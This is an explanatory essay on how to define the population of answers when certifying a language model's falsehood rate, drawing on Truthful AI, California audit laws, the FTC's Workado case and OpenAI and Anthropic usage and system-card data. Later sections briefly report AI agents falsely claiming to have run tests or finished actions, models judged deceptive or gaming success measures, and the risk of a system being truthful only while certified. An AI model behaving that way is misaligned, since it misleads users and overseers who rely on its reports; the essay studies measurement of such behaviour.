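# Defining the target usage population when certifying the falsehood rate of a deployed language model

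## What a certified falsehood rate describes

Large language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They answer questions in fluent prose on almost any subject, and some of what they write is false. A model's falsehood rate is the share of its answers that contain a false statement. A falsehood certificate would be an independent body's statement that this rate is below a stated threshold, such as 2%. People who cannot test a model themselves could then rely on that body's testing.

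A falsehood rate is the share of a particular set of answers that are false. One model may answer homework questions in a phone app, write product descriptions for an online shop and summarise contracts for a law firm, in dozens of languages. Its falsehood rate can differ widely between these uses, since some questions are harder and some products give the model reliable documents to work from. "Under 2% of answers" therefore has no definite meaning until the certifier specifies which answers, from what period and in what proportions. The certificate's target population is the full set of answers that the certified rate is meant to describe.

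### Where the proposal comes from

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) argued in *Truthful AI* for certifying the truthfulness of AI systems. They worried less about honest mistakes than about statements a system selects because they serve some purpose, such as closing a sale, regardless of whether they are true. One system could make such statements to millions of people, tailoring each one to its listener. Human law on lying often depends on intent, which is hard to establish in a machine, so they proposed comparing what a system states with the facts and setting aside what it "believes".

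*Truthful AI* (Evans et al., 2021) proposes that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", meaning statements that AI systems of the day should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. A plain falsehood rate counts every false statement, including those that no current system could have caught, which makes it easier to explain but somewhat harsher on the developer.

A certification body would test each system before release and certify it only if it met the truthfulness standard. After release, an adjudication body would apply the same standard to particular statements that somebody had challenged. Evans and colleagues left open whether companies should set up these bodies or governments should create them by law. They also warned that political interests might capture the evaluators and use the standard for censorship.

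*Truthful AI* (Evans et al., 2021) suggests measuring how many negligent falsehoods a system states on average "on some distribution of inputs", which could be counted per claim, word, question or conversation. The figures below count answers, and counting claims instead can change a rate considerably. The paper also suggests searching for the worst falsehoods a system can produce, which an average does not capture. A model could state falsehoods in only 1% of its answers and still give a dangerous reply to some rare question.

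Evans and colleagues see two large obstacles to measuring the average. The first is the amount of checking required. If a system states a negligent falsehood on one input in 1,000, the test needs at least thousands of inputs, more than people can practically check by hand. The second is that the test inputs have to resemble what real users send. Hired testers may not behave like customers, and automated testers may behave so differently from people that a system could be truthful throughout its certification and then lie to the public. Adjudication avoids this second problem because it deals with real conversations. Evans and colleagues suggest that certifiers also use real conversations, by searching a system's first few hundred after release if the users consent. For a minor update to an existing model, they suggest that conversations with the previous version could supply realistic test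 material.

This discussion assumes a single deployment distribution, which suits a chatbot that everyone reaches in the same way. But Evans and colleagues also argue that standards can vary by domain, since users may want one standard for AI that provides legal information and another for AI that recommends television programmes. If they are right, an average falsehood rate across both domains is a poor test of either standard. They did not work out how to combine an average with domain standards. The question was hardly pressing in 2021, when GPT-3 was their main example of a language model. It matters more for a model with many products built on it, because the meaning of the certificate depends on the answer.

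### Whether anyone issues such certificates

As of October 2026, no organization is known to certify the truthfulness of language models, although a small scheme could exist unnoticed. The closest laws are two on independent AI assessment that California Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, but neither creates a truthfulness certificate.

Senate Bill 813 concerns "independent verification organizations" (IVOs), AI auditors that the state's Government Operations Agency designates as having shown expertise in assessing an AI system's risks and in choosing the metrics and methods for doing so. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the agency until 1 January 2028 to develop application requirements, designation criteria and procedures for suspending an IVO. An IVO may accept payment from the company it assesses, but the payment may not depend on the result.

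The scheme is voluntary, so developers can operate in California without hiring an IVO or undergoing an audit. The agency must publish a notice that its criteria are not a state endorsement of any AI system or model. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed an identified standard is relevant but not conclusive evidence. In his office's press release, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, described its purpose as assessing safety risks.

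The text does not mention truthfulness or falsehoods, but it does not exclude them. Applicants propose their own benchmarks, metrics and methodologies, so an auditor could in principle propose a falsehood rate as one of its measures. The agency has yet to write the criteria that will determine whether false answers count as a relevant "risk".

Assembly Bill 1405 deals with AI auditors. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the same agency must set up a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. A covered audit assesses only the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system or model needs for compliance with state law. An auditor could complete such an audit, and find that a company has sound procedures for handling errors, without checking whether any of the model's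 answers were true.

One provision of the registry law is relevant to populations. It requires the auditor's report to state the audit's scope and limitations, including matters within the scope that the auditor did not assess and material gaps in the available evidence or access. A falsehood certificate would need much the same disclosures. However, the auditor must give this report to the company under audit, and the law's list of what the agency publishes covers registration details, such as the auditor's operating procedure, but not audit reports. A member of the public who saw only the headline result would not learn what it left out.

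### Population, frame, stratum and weight

The terms for describing what a rate covers come from survey statistics, where researchers also have to draw conclusions about a large group by examining only part of it.

The target population is every answer that the certificate is meant to describe. For a falsehood rate, it consists of eligible answers, meaning those that make checkable factual claims, so it would normally exclude poems and greetings. The sampling frame is the traffic from which the certifier can draw a sample. Ideally the frame and the population would be the same. Any part of the population missing from the frame is the coverage gap.

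A stratum is a part of the population that gets its own estimate. Strata might be languages, countries or surfaces. A surface is a route by which people reach the model, such as a consumer chat app or the developer API, which other companies' software uses to send requests to the model. Each eligible answer must belong to exactly one stratum, because counting an answer twice would distort the total. If a hospital's assistant reaches the model through the API, for example, the certifier has to decide whether its answers count as API traffic or medical traffic.

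A weight is the number by which the certifier multiplies a stratum's rate when combining the strata into one figure. The simplest weight is the stratum's share of all eligible answers. (A certifier could also use stakes weights, which make an error count for more where it is likely to do more harm.) With shares as weights, the overall rate is:

overall falsehood rate = sum over all strata of (share of answers × falsehood rate in that stratum)

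The table applies this formula to an invented model with four surfaces. The figures are made up, and the threshold for certification is 2%.

| Surface (invented example) | Share of answers | Falsehood rate | Share × rate | Under 2%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer chat | 60% | 1.0% | 0.60% | Yes |
| Developer API | 25% | 4.0% | 1.00% | No |
| Enterprise assistants | 10% | 1.5% | 0.15% | Yes |
| Medical and legal products | 5% | 3.0% | 0.15% | No |
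| All surfaces | 100% | | 1.90% | Yes |

The model passes with an overall falsehood rate of 1.9%, although two of its four surfaces fail the same threshold and the API's rate is twice the permitted level. Out of every 1,000 answers, 19 contain a falsehood, and 10 of those come from the API, which handles only a quarter of the traffic. The overall rate is below the threshold because consumer chat has a low rate and a large share of the traffic.

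The 1.9% is a correct figure, and for some purposes the right one. A regulator who wanted to know how much false material the model produces in total would want the overall rate, and 70% of the answers do come from surfaces that pass. But a software company choosing a model for use through the API would learn very little from it, and a patient using one of the medical products would be misled if she took it as the chance that her own answer contains an error. (Even the 3.0% for her row is an average over medical and legal products together.)

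The overall rate also depends on each surface's share of traffic, which the developer does not fully control. Suppose the model stays the same and every surface keeps its falsehood rate, but five percentage points of traffic move from consumer chat to the API. The overall rate rises to 2.05% and the model fails certification.

Errors in the frame can distort the rate as much as errors in the shares. Suppose that the developer's contracts with API customers prevent the certifier from reading API traffic. The certifier samples the other three surfaces and finds a rate of 1.2% (0.90% divided by the 75% of traffic that remains), well under the true overall rate of 1.9%. A larger sample would only give a more precise estimate for those three surfaces. A certificate that gave 1.2% as the rate for "the model" would be false, even if every measurement behind it were accurate.

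### A real case: Workado's 98 percent

No falsehood certificates exist yet, but advertised accuracy figures have gone wrong in this way. In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal law against deceptive advertising, brought such a case against Workado, an Arizona company formerly known as Content at Scale AI. Workado sold an "AI Content Detector" that estimates whether a person or a program such as ChatGPT wrote a piece of text. The FTC alleged that the company advertised the tool as "98 percent" accurate, but that independent testing found it 53 percent accurate on general-purpose content.

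The FTC's *Complaint* traces the higher figure to students in Norway, who built Workado's underlying model for an undergraduate thesis and released it as open source. They designed it to detect machine-written academic text and trained it on research abstracts, half written by humans and half by ChatGPT. In their tests, it classified academic text with 98.3% accuracy but did much worse on non-academic text. They posted both results publicly.

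Workado applied the 98.3% to a different population. Its customers were mainly advertisers, marketers, students and other writers, who typically submitted marketing copy and other plain prose. Workado advertised that the detector was trained on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays, and that it worked on text from Claude, Bard and GPT-4 as well as ChatGPT. According to the FTC, the developers had fine-tuned it using only academic text and no AI program other than ChatGPT. Workado ran no tests of its own under the new conditions.

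The FTC did not dispute that the students had obtained 98.3%. It objected that the figure described academic text, whereas Workado's claim, as the FTC read it in its *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025), covered "all types of text" from generative AI programs.

The press release gives the detector's accuracy on general-purpose content as 53%. According to the complaint, 53.2% is the share of *AI-written* non-academic texts that the model correctly identified, and its best accuracy on non-academic text by humans and AI together was 74.5%. The model must therefore have done much better on human writing. If the test set held equal numbers of each kind and both figures came from the same run, which the complaint does not specify, the model classified about 96% of the human texts correctly. An editor whose contributors wrote everything themselves would then have found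 the detector nearly always right. A marketer checking whether AI-drafted copy would pass as human, one of the uses Workado advertised, would have found it right about half the time. The FTC was describing the marketer's case when it compared the tool to a coin toss.

The FTC approved the final order by three votes to none after a public comment period. Workado may no longer make claims about the effectiveness of its AI detection products unless it has competent and reliable evidence at the time, and it must keep that evidence. The company settled without admitting or denying the allegations (FTC, *Decision and Order*, 2025), so no court ruled on the argument. The argument would still apply to a falsehood certificate with little change. If the developer of the invented model above used its certified 1.9% to sell API access, it would be quoting an average to customers whose own rate was 4.0%.

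## The unit counted and the answers that belong in the population

The invented model's 1.0% falsehood rate in consumer chat depends on what the certifier counts and which answers are eligible. The certifier could count users, conversations, answers, claims or tokens (the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes). Each choice defines a different population, so the same model can pass or fail depending on which one the certifier uses.

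### From users to tokens

Suppose 100 people use a chat product. Ten heavy users send 90 questions each, and 3% of the answers they receive are false. The other 90 people send 10 questions each, and 1% of their answers are false. Each group receives 900 answers, so the heavy users get 27 false answers and the light users get 9. That makes 36 false answers in 1,800, or 2.0%. If the certifier instead calculates a rate for each person and averages over people, the heavy users count for only a tenth of the result, and the rate is 1.2%.

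The product fails an "under 2%" test if the falsehood rate is calculated per answer, but passes if it is calculated per user. The per-answer rate describes the product's output, half of which goes to ten people. The per-user rate describes the average customer, and it would stay low even if the rates for the heaviest users were much higher.

A certificate could also give the share of people who received at least one false answer. If errors are independent, that is about 94% of the heavy users and 10% of the light users, or 18% of everyone. This share grows the longer the certifier observes users, so it can't be interpreted without a stated period. The share of conversations containing a falsehood similarly grows with their length. If each answer has a 2% chance of being false, a conversation of five answers has a 9.6% chance of containing a falsehood, and a conversation of 20 answers has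 a 33% chance. A developer whose customers have long conversations would therefore get a worse rate per conversation from the same model.

An answer can contain several claims, and someone has to decide how to separate them. "Marie Curie, born in Warsaw in 1867, won two Nobel Prizes" could count as one claim or three. If the model gets only the year wrong, the sentence's falsehood rate is 100% if it counts as one claim and one-third if it counts as three.

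A developer can lower a rate per claim by adding easy true claims. An answer with one false claim in five has an error rate of 20%, and five more true but trivial claims bring it down to 10%. Any padding lowers a rate per token too. A rate per answer instead favours short answers, because every extra claim is another chance to be wrong.

Of these units, the answer seems the best basis for a certificate aimed at the public, because people read and act on answers, and padding an answer with true claims does not lower the rate. But reporting only the rate per answer penalises a model for being thorough, so the certifier should also publish the number of claims per answer.

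### What OpenAI measured on ChatGPT traffic

OpenAI has published both kinds of rate for the same answers. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on the model's testing that came out with its release in August 2025, describes a test on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, with web browsing switched on. A language model with web access graded the answers, looking for major and minor factual errors. The company tested two GPT-5 models, the fast gpt-5-main and the slower gpt-5-thinking, against the models they replaced, GPT-4o and o3. OpenAI charted these results:

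| Model | Claims with any error | Answers with at least one major error | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

None of the four would earn a 2% certificate on either measure. The order of the models also depends on the measure. Per claim, o3 does very slightly better than GPT-4o, but per answer it does worse, probably in part because its answers contain more claims. (The gaps between these two models are small enough that they could be noise.)

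The two percentage columns also differ in severity, because the claim rate includes minor errors while the answer rate counts only answers with a major one. If 7.2 correct claims are 95.5% of the total, a typical gpt-5-thinking answer contains about 7.5 claims, and there is roughly one wrong claim for every three answers. The share of gpt-5-thinking's answers with any error could be anywhere from 4.8%, if the wrong claims are concentrated in a few answers, to about a third, if they are spread out. That share is unpublished, and a certificate that few answers contain "a false statement" would need it. A certificate that used the 4.8% instead would have to state that it covered only major errors, and define "major".

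The measured rate also depends on the grader. OpenAI had people independently assess claims that the grader had extracted, and they agreed with it on whether a claim was factual 75% of the time. If those claims were a fair sample of all claims, the disagreement would be several times larger than the error rate being measured. OpenAI inspected the disagreements by hand and found that the grader tended to be right, having spotted errors that the people had missed. That is reassuring, but OpenAI did the inspection itself, so an independent certifier would need to repeat it. If the grader does find more errors than people do, a certifier using human checkers would get a lower falsehood rate from the same answers.

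The newest OpenAI card that appears to report the same two measures is the *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, published in December 2025 for GPT-5.2. OpenAI judged GPT-5.2 Thinking on par with its predecessors or slightly better, and reported a hallucination rate below 1% in each of five fields, including law, finance and news, when the model could browse. The card gives the overall rates only in charts. AIGazine, a minor news site and a weak source, puts them at 0.8% of claims and 5.8% of answers. The gap is consistent with *Introducing GPT-5.2*, where OpenAI explains that error rates are far lower per claim than per answer because most answers contain many claims. On AIGazine's figures, GPT-5.2 Thinking would meet a 2% threshold per claim but far exceed it per answer.

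AIGazine's figures for the older gpt-5-thinking are stranger, at 1.1% of claims and 7.3% of answers, against 4.5% and 4.8% in August. If they are accurate, the model's claim rate fell by three-quarters within four months while its answer rate rose by half. OpenAI may have updated the model, drawn different prompts or changed the grader. A grader that split answers into many more claims could account for much of the fall in the claim rate. Whatever the reason, a certifier cannot compare two rates per claim unless the same method produced both lists of claims.

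For the comparison in its launch post, OpenAI set the model's reasoning effort to the maximum available. The target population consists of answers, and many customers receive answers produced with less effort, so a test that uses real prompts may still not represent that population.

Later OpenAI system cards instead use conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, which are harder than ordinary traffic. Even so, they show that counting claims and counting answers can give very different results. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the model's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but that its answers contained an error only 3% less often, because it made more claims per answer. The first figure is better for advertising, but the second is closer to what a customer who needs a whole answer to be right would experience.

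### Which answers are eligible

Only answers with checkable claims are eligible, because including other answers would dilute the falsehood rate. Suppose a certifier samples 1,000 answers, of which 400 are poems, greetings and reworded emails, and finds 15 falsehoods. The rate is 1.5% of all answers but 2.5% of eligible ones. If all answers counted, a developer could pass because many of its customers ask for poems.

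The rule affects a lot of traffic. OpenAI lists writing, coding and health among ChatGPT's most common uses, and much of the writing and coding is hard to classify. Deciding claim by claim is easier than sorting whole answers into types. In a short story, a detective's false alibi is part of the fiction, but a note beneath the story about when the railway opened is a factual claim. A book review may combine an opinion that can't be checked, such as that a novel is dull, with a checkable fact, such as the year it won a prize.

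A certifier would usually treat a bug in code as a defect in the product rather than a falsehood, but the text around the code can make false claims. If the model says a function sorts a list from smallest to largest and the function does the reverse, the explanation is false, and the certifier can prove it by running the program.

A translation should be judged by whether it matches the original. If a customer asks for a French version of a leaflet that gives a false cure for arthritis, a faithful translation will contain the false cure, and counting it as a falsehood would blame the model for the leaflet's mistake. A translation that corrected the cure without saying so would be inaccurate. The same applies to summaries. Automated graders sometimes get this wrong. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5's low score on one of the company's tests for hateful content came from requests to translate hateful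 text, which OpenAI's policies allow.

A certifier also needs to see what the user supplied. OpenAI suspects that its monitors mistakenly flagged some "fabricated facts" because personal details had been removed from the conversations before testing. Presumably an answer can look invented when the name or document it relied on is missing from the question.

Certifiers can easily overlook the statements an AI agent makes about its own work. An agent is a model that uses tools to carry out tasks, such as editing files or searching the web, and then reports back. "I ran the tests and they all passed" is a factual claim, and the customer may rely on it more than on any fact about the world. A web search can't check this claim, so the certifier needs a log of what the agent did.

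These false reports are common enough to matter. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a coding test that counted misleading final reports, including false claims to have completed an action, checked a result or begun work in the background. OpenAI chose tasks likely to provoke dishonesty, so the rates do not carry over to normal use. For ordinary traffic, the GPT-5.2 card reports that automated monitors, reading the model's reasoning in large samples from trials before release, judged GPT-5.2 Thinking deceptive 1.6% of the time, against 7.7% for GPT-5.1 Thinking. This category includes overconfidence and gaming the measure of success, which need not involve false statements, as well as invented facts and citations, which are also ordinary factual errors. Still, 1.6% is most of a 2% allowance. A certificate that left out agents' reports would miss a kind of falsehood that matters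 more as people hand over longer tasks.

Some claims remain unsettled even after checking. In a separate test on public benchmark questions, OpenAI had its o3 model list every factual claim "relevant to the prompt" in an answer, then check the claims online in batches of ten and mark each as true, false or unsure. Suppose 15 of 1,000 claims are marked false and 30 unsure. The falsehood rate is 1.5% if the unsure claims count as true and 4.5% if they count as false. Excluding them gives about the same rate as counting them as true, but removes the obscure claims on which a model is likely to be weakest. A certifier should publish the unsure share. If that share is larger than the threshold, the certificate implies more precision than the checking allows.

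### Answers that decline to answer

"I don't know" makes no checkable claim about the subject, so it seems ineligible for the population. The choice between counting it and leaving it out can reverse a comparison between two models. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the relevant breakdown for two models on SimpleQA, a set of short questions with one right answer each. The GPT-5 card gives the corresponding figures for gpt-5-thinking, and the remaining responses are abstentions. None of the models could search the web in this test.

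| Model | Declined | Right | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of questions attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 5% | 55% | 40% | 42% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% | 54% |
| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% | 76% |

Over all questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini is wrong much less often than the larger gpt-5-thinking. But when it does answer, it is more likely to be wrong than right (26 wrong out of 48 attempts), and gpt-5-thinking's answers are more reliable. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI uses the rate over all questions, 26% for gpt-5-thinking-mini, as the "hallucination rate".

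The falsehood rate over all questions measures how often a person who asks something gets a false answer. OpenAI argues that a wrong answer is worse than an admission of uncertainty, and that scoring only for accuracy encourages models to guess. For example, o4-mini is more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini, at 24% to 22%, but gives almost three times as many wrong answers. A certificate that put no value on declining to answer would also reward guessing.

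If refusals count in the denominator, a developer can get a model certified by making it refuse more questions. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 30 wrong, a rate of 3%. If the developer makes it decline 400 of those questions at random, about 18 wrong answers remain, and the rate over all questions falls to 1.8%. The model is less useful but no more reliable, since its rate over the 600 questions it attempted is still about 3%. If only attempted questions count, declining lowers the rate only when the model tends to decline questions it would have got wrong, which is the behaviour people should want.

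It is better to certify the falsehood rate over attempted answers and report the share of questions the model declined beside it. This follows the definition of an eligible answer and lets a reader calculate the rate over all questions by multiplying the certified rate by the share attempted. A hedged response that still gives a specific answer, such as "probably 1912, but check", should count as an attempt. Otherwise, a developer could add the same words to every answer and have them all counted as abstentions.

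Sometimes a customer's instructions don't allow the model to decline. OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 Thinking questions about images after removing the images. The model answered anyway in 54% of cases when the instructions on the form of the answer were lenient, and in 88.8% when they were strict, such as "Only output an integer". A business that feeds a model's replies straight into a spreadsheet may impose the same kind of restriction. The model's answers belong in the population because the business uses the numbers, but the instructions are partly responsible for them.

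### Why answers from one conversation are not independent

After settling the unit and the eligible answers, the certifier draws a sample. The usual formula for its margin of error assumes that each answer is independent evidence, which isn't true of answers from the same conversation. If the model misreads a contract in its first answer, it will probably repeat the mistake in the next four, and the certifier learns much less from those five false answers than from five given to unrelated users.

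Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, the factor by which clustering increases the variance of an estimate:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of answers sampled per conversation, and ρ is the correlation between answers in the same conversation. If ρ is 0, the answers are independent and the design effect is 1. If ρ is 1, the answers in a conversation are either all true or all false, so each conversation provides only as much evidence as a single answer. The effective sample size is the number of answers divided by the design effect.

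Suppose the certifier samples 200 conversations of 10 answers each and finds that 1.3% of the 2,000 answers are false. If it treats the answers as independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.8% to 1.8%, and the model seems to be safely under 2%. If the correlation ρ between answers in the same conversation is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, and the 2,000 answers give about as much information as 714 independent ones. The estimate is still 1.3%, but the interval now runs from about 0.5% to 2.1%, so the certifier can no longer rule out a rate above 2%. The value of 0.2 is assumed for this example, and a certifier would have to estimate the correlation from its own sample.

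The same person may also ask similar questions in many conversations, so the certifier may need to treat the user as the cluster. Heavy users then raise the design effect by more than their share of users. In the example with 100 users, the average person receives 18 answers, but half of all answers go to people who received 90 and half to people who received 10, so m in the formula should be 50. If ρ were 0.05, the design effect would be 3.45, compared with 1.85 for an m of 18.

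A certifier could take a single answer from each conversation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a similar method for other kinds of misbehaviour, in which the company takes conversations representative of recent traffic with the previous model, has the new model rewrite the final answer and grades the result. This tests the new model on realistic questions before it has any users, but it has two drawbacks for a falsehood certificate. The earlier answers in each conversation come from the old model, so the new one may build on mistakes it would not have made, or avoid mistakes it would have made. And if every conversation has the same chance of selection, an answer in a long conversation is less likely to be sampled than one in a short conversation, so the unit is effectively the conversation rather than the answer. The certifier can correct for this by picking a random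 answer from each conversation, rather than the last, and weighting it by the number of eligible answers in that conversation.

Readers can check none of this unless the developer publishes the make-up of the sample. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reported that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave the model's hallucination rate as 4.2%, then as 2%, and then as 4.2% again. A spokesperson told her that most evaluations have noise "within a few percentage points", depending on the exact version of the model, the set-up and the run. That noise is as large as the threshold itself. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, complained that the system card did not even give the number of test items. For a sample of real conversations, readers would need the number of answers and also the number of conversations and users they came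 from.

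## The measured usage mix and the traffic that logs leave out

In the invented example, the certifier knows that 60% of the model's answers come from consumer chat and 25% from the API. No developer appears to have published such a breakdown for a real model. A certifier would have to piece together the usage mix from OpenAI's and Anthropic's studies of how people use particular products, each of which leaves out some traffic.

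### What people ask ChatGPT

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of consumer chat. By July 2025 ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users, who sent 18 billion messages a week. The researchers sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and had a language model label one message from each, so that no person read the messages.

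The share of messages unrelated to paid work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% a year later. Work messages more than tripled over that year, from 213 million to 716 million a day, but other messages grew eightfold, from 238 million to 1.9 billion. Most of the shift came from existing users changing what they asked for, rather than from new users with different habits.

The topics changed too:

| Topic | Share of messages, mid-2024 | Share of messages, mid-2025 |
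|---|---|---|
| Writing | 36% | 24% |
| Practical guidance (tutoring, how-to advice, ideas) | 29% | 29% |
| Seeking information | 14% | 24% |
| Technical help | 12% | 5% |
| Multimedia | 2% | 7% |

These shifts probably meant that more of ChatGPT's answers contained claims that count toward a falsehood rate. A request for facts about a person or a product nearly always produces checkable claims. About two-thirds of the writing messages asked ChatGPT to edit, summarise or translate text the user supplied, and many of those answers contain no factual claims of the model's own.

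A certifier can't use shares of messages directly as weights. Suppose consumer chat accounts for 80% of a model's messages and half of its answers are eligible, while the API accounts for the other 20% and 90% of its answers are eligible. Chat then supplies 69% of the eligible answers, so the API's weight is 31% instead of 20%.

Chatterji and colleagues studied only ChatGPT's Free, Plus and Pro plans, not its business, enterprise or education plans. Within the consumer plans, they excluded users who had opted out of sharing their messages for model training, users who gave their age as under 18, and users who were not logged in. They also excluded deleted conversations and deactivated or banned accounts.

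The study's daily totals, however, are exact counts for all consumer plans. The figure of 716 million work messages a day therefore depends on the assumption that people outside the sample use ChatGPT for work as often as people in it. That is reasonable in a study of broad trends, but a certifier would need some evidence to assume that falsehoods are as frequent outside the sample as in it.

OpenAI now publishes regular usage figures called Signals. According to Rediff's *India's Use Of ChatGPT 4 Times Global Average* (2026), the February 2026 release put work at 30% of ChatGPT use globally and 35% in India. The global share was 27% in June 2025, but a change of season or method could explain a difference that small. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) covers only consumer plans, including the new Go plan. It leaves out the enterprise and education products and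 Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and OpenAI acknowledges that it therefore understates total use at work and in education. So a certifier knows that the work figure is too low, but not by how much.

### Claude in chat and through the API

Anthropic's Economic Index is a series of reports on how people use Claude. It samples conversations from Claude.ai, the consumer chat product, and from the "first-party" part of API traffic, meaning requests that customers send directly to Anthropic. Claude itself labels the conversations.

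Anthropic's January report, *Economic primitives* (2026), used data from November 2025. Computer and mathematical tasks, most of them coding, made up 34% of Claude.ai conversations and 46% of first-party API traffic. Education came second on Claude.ai, at 15%, while office and administrative work made up 13% of API traffic. By contrast, only 4.2% of consumer ChatGPT messages were about computer programming. The two companies' categories don't match exactly, but the difference is too large for a certifier to apply one company's usage mix to another's model.

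The March report, *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026), sampled a million conversations from 5 to 12 February 2026. It found that coursework had fallen from 19% to 12% of Claude.ai conversations since November, while personal use had risen from 35% to 42%. By subtraction, work stayed at 46%. Anthropic attributes part of the fall in coursework to winter breaks in some countries and part of the rise in personal use to a wave of new, more casual users. Two samples three months apart cannot show whether the fall in coursework is due to school holidays or is a lasting change.

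Anthropic also reports that coding is moving from chat to the API, where its coding agent, Claude Code, has grown quickly. Since August 2025, it reports, the share of computer and mathematical tasks has risen by 14% in the API and fallen by 18% on Claude.ai. The direction is plausible, but the levels are hard to reconcile. The category makes up 35% of Claude.ai conversations in the March report, so an 18% fall implies a starting share of about 43%, which is above the 40% peak listed for March 2025 in the January report. Anthropic may have changed a definition or a base between the reports, and a certifier would have to find out which before using either report's figure as a weight.

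Moving work from one product to another also changes how much of it appears in the logs. Claude Code splits a coding job into many small API calls, and Anthropic's system labels them as separate tasks. If a programmer moves an afternoon's work from chat to Claude Code, the Claude.ai count might fall by one conversation while the API count rises by many records. The API's share of traffic would rise even if nobody did any more coding.

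For its June 2026 report, Anthropic replaced the week-long samples with continuous sampling. Personal use made up about 35% of conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends, in chat and in Cowork, an agent for longer office tasks. On 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May.

Swings of this size could decide whether a model passes. Suppose 3% of a model's answers to personal questions are false and 1% of its other answers are. Its falsehood rate would be 1.7% on a weekday and about 2.0% on a Saturday, so a developer could change the result by choosing which days to sample.

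The June report also shows that the usage mix depends on the model. Opus, one of Anthropic's more powerful classes of model, served 54% of Claude Code sessions but only 10% of chat and Cowork conversations. If the two groups were the same size, 84% of Opus sessions would come from Claude Code. A certificate for Opus would then need very different weights from one for "Claude", but the published shares by task mostly describe Claude as a whole.

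In November 2026, Anthropic's dashboard for the index still listed June as its last update. A narrower study published that month covered 207,049 sessions of research use. It found data analysis in 33.7% of Claude sessions and 48.1% of Claude Code sessions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis*. Requests therefore differed between the two products even among people doing similar work.

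### Languages and countries

More than half of ChatGPT's active consumer users now mainly use a language other than English, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Users Are Now Mostly Non-English*, which reports OpenAI's data. The most common of these languages are Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic. A falsehood rate measured only on English answers would leave out the main language of most users.

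These figures are shares of users, but certifying a falsehood rate requires shares of answers. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* assigns each user one primary language, the one they write the most messages in. Someone who writes 40% of their messages in Hindi, 35% in English and 25% in Marathi counts as a Hindi user. If everyone in a city wrote this way, the data would show only Hindi, although 60% of the messages would be in English or Marathi. OpenAI also limits the series to adults and to languages with at least a million active users, so it omits the smallest languages, for which a model has usually had the least training text.

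Country figures mostly measure how intensively people use a product. Anthropic's usage index divides a country's share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population, so a value of 1 means use is proportional to population. In the June 2026 data for 121 countries, reported in El Observador's *Uruguay lidera América Latina en uso per cápita de Claude*, Australia comes first at 6.40, Brazil has 0.96 and Haiti has 0.14. To get a country's weight, a certifier has to multiply its index by its population share. A country with 0.5% of the world's working-age people and an index of 6.40 would account for 3.2% of Claude's use.

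The United States, India, Japan, the United Kingdom and South Korea had the most total Claude.ai use in November 2025. The share of use for coursework was highest in the poorest countries, and the share for personal purposes was highest in the richest.

Anthropic's January report breaks down use by country for Claude.ai but not for the API. API use is harder to break down this way because the customer may be in a different country from the person who reads the answer. For example, a German software company may run a help desk for customers in Turkey. OpenAI's *How India uses ChatGPT* places India among the company's top five countries for API users, but a ranking of customers doesn't show each country's share of answers.

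Both companies also have too little data to report on some countries. OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* has complete estimates for 111 countries, and OpenAI's ranking of countries by messages per person omits places where the company lacks enough data or does not operate.

### Traffic that nobody can sample

A certifier can check an answer only if the developer can access the records of the computers that produced it, has stored the answer, and has terms with the user that allow it to analyse the text. An outside auditor also needs permission to read the answer, so the auditor's sampling frame is usually smaller than the developer's.

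When a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers learned in training), anyone can run the model on their own machines, and the developer sees neither the answers nor how many there are. Download counts are a poor guide to usage, because one download may serve a hobbyist and another a company with a million customers. Some users also retrain their copies, and the certifier has to decide whether a retrained copy is still the certified model.

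The Economic Index's API sample covers only traffic that customers send through Anthropic directly, so it leaves out customers who buy access to Claude through their Amazon, Google or Microsoft cloud accounts. These sales brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*.

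The cloud platforms' share of all Claude's answers could be well below 48%, so that figure doesn't show what share of answers the index misses. Many chat users pay nothing, so their answers bring in no revenue, and Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* reports that most of the company's revenue comes from businesses that pay by the token. The platforms' share of business use might be higher.

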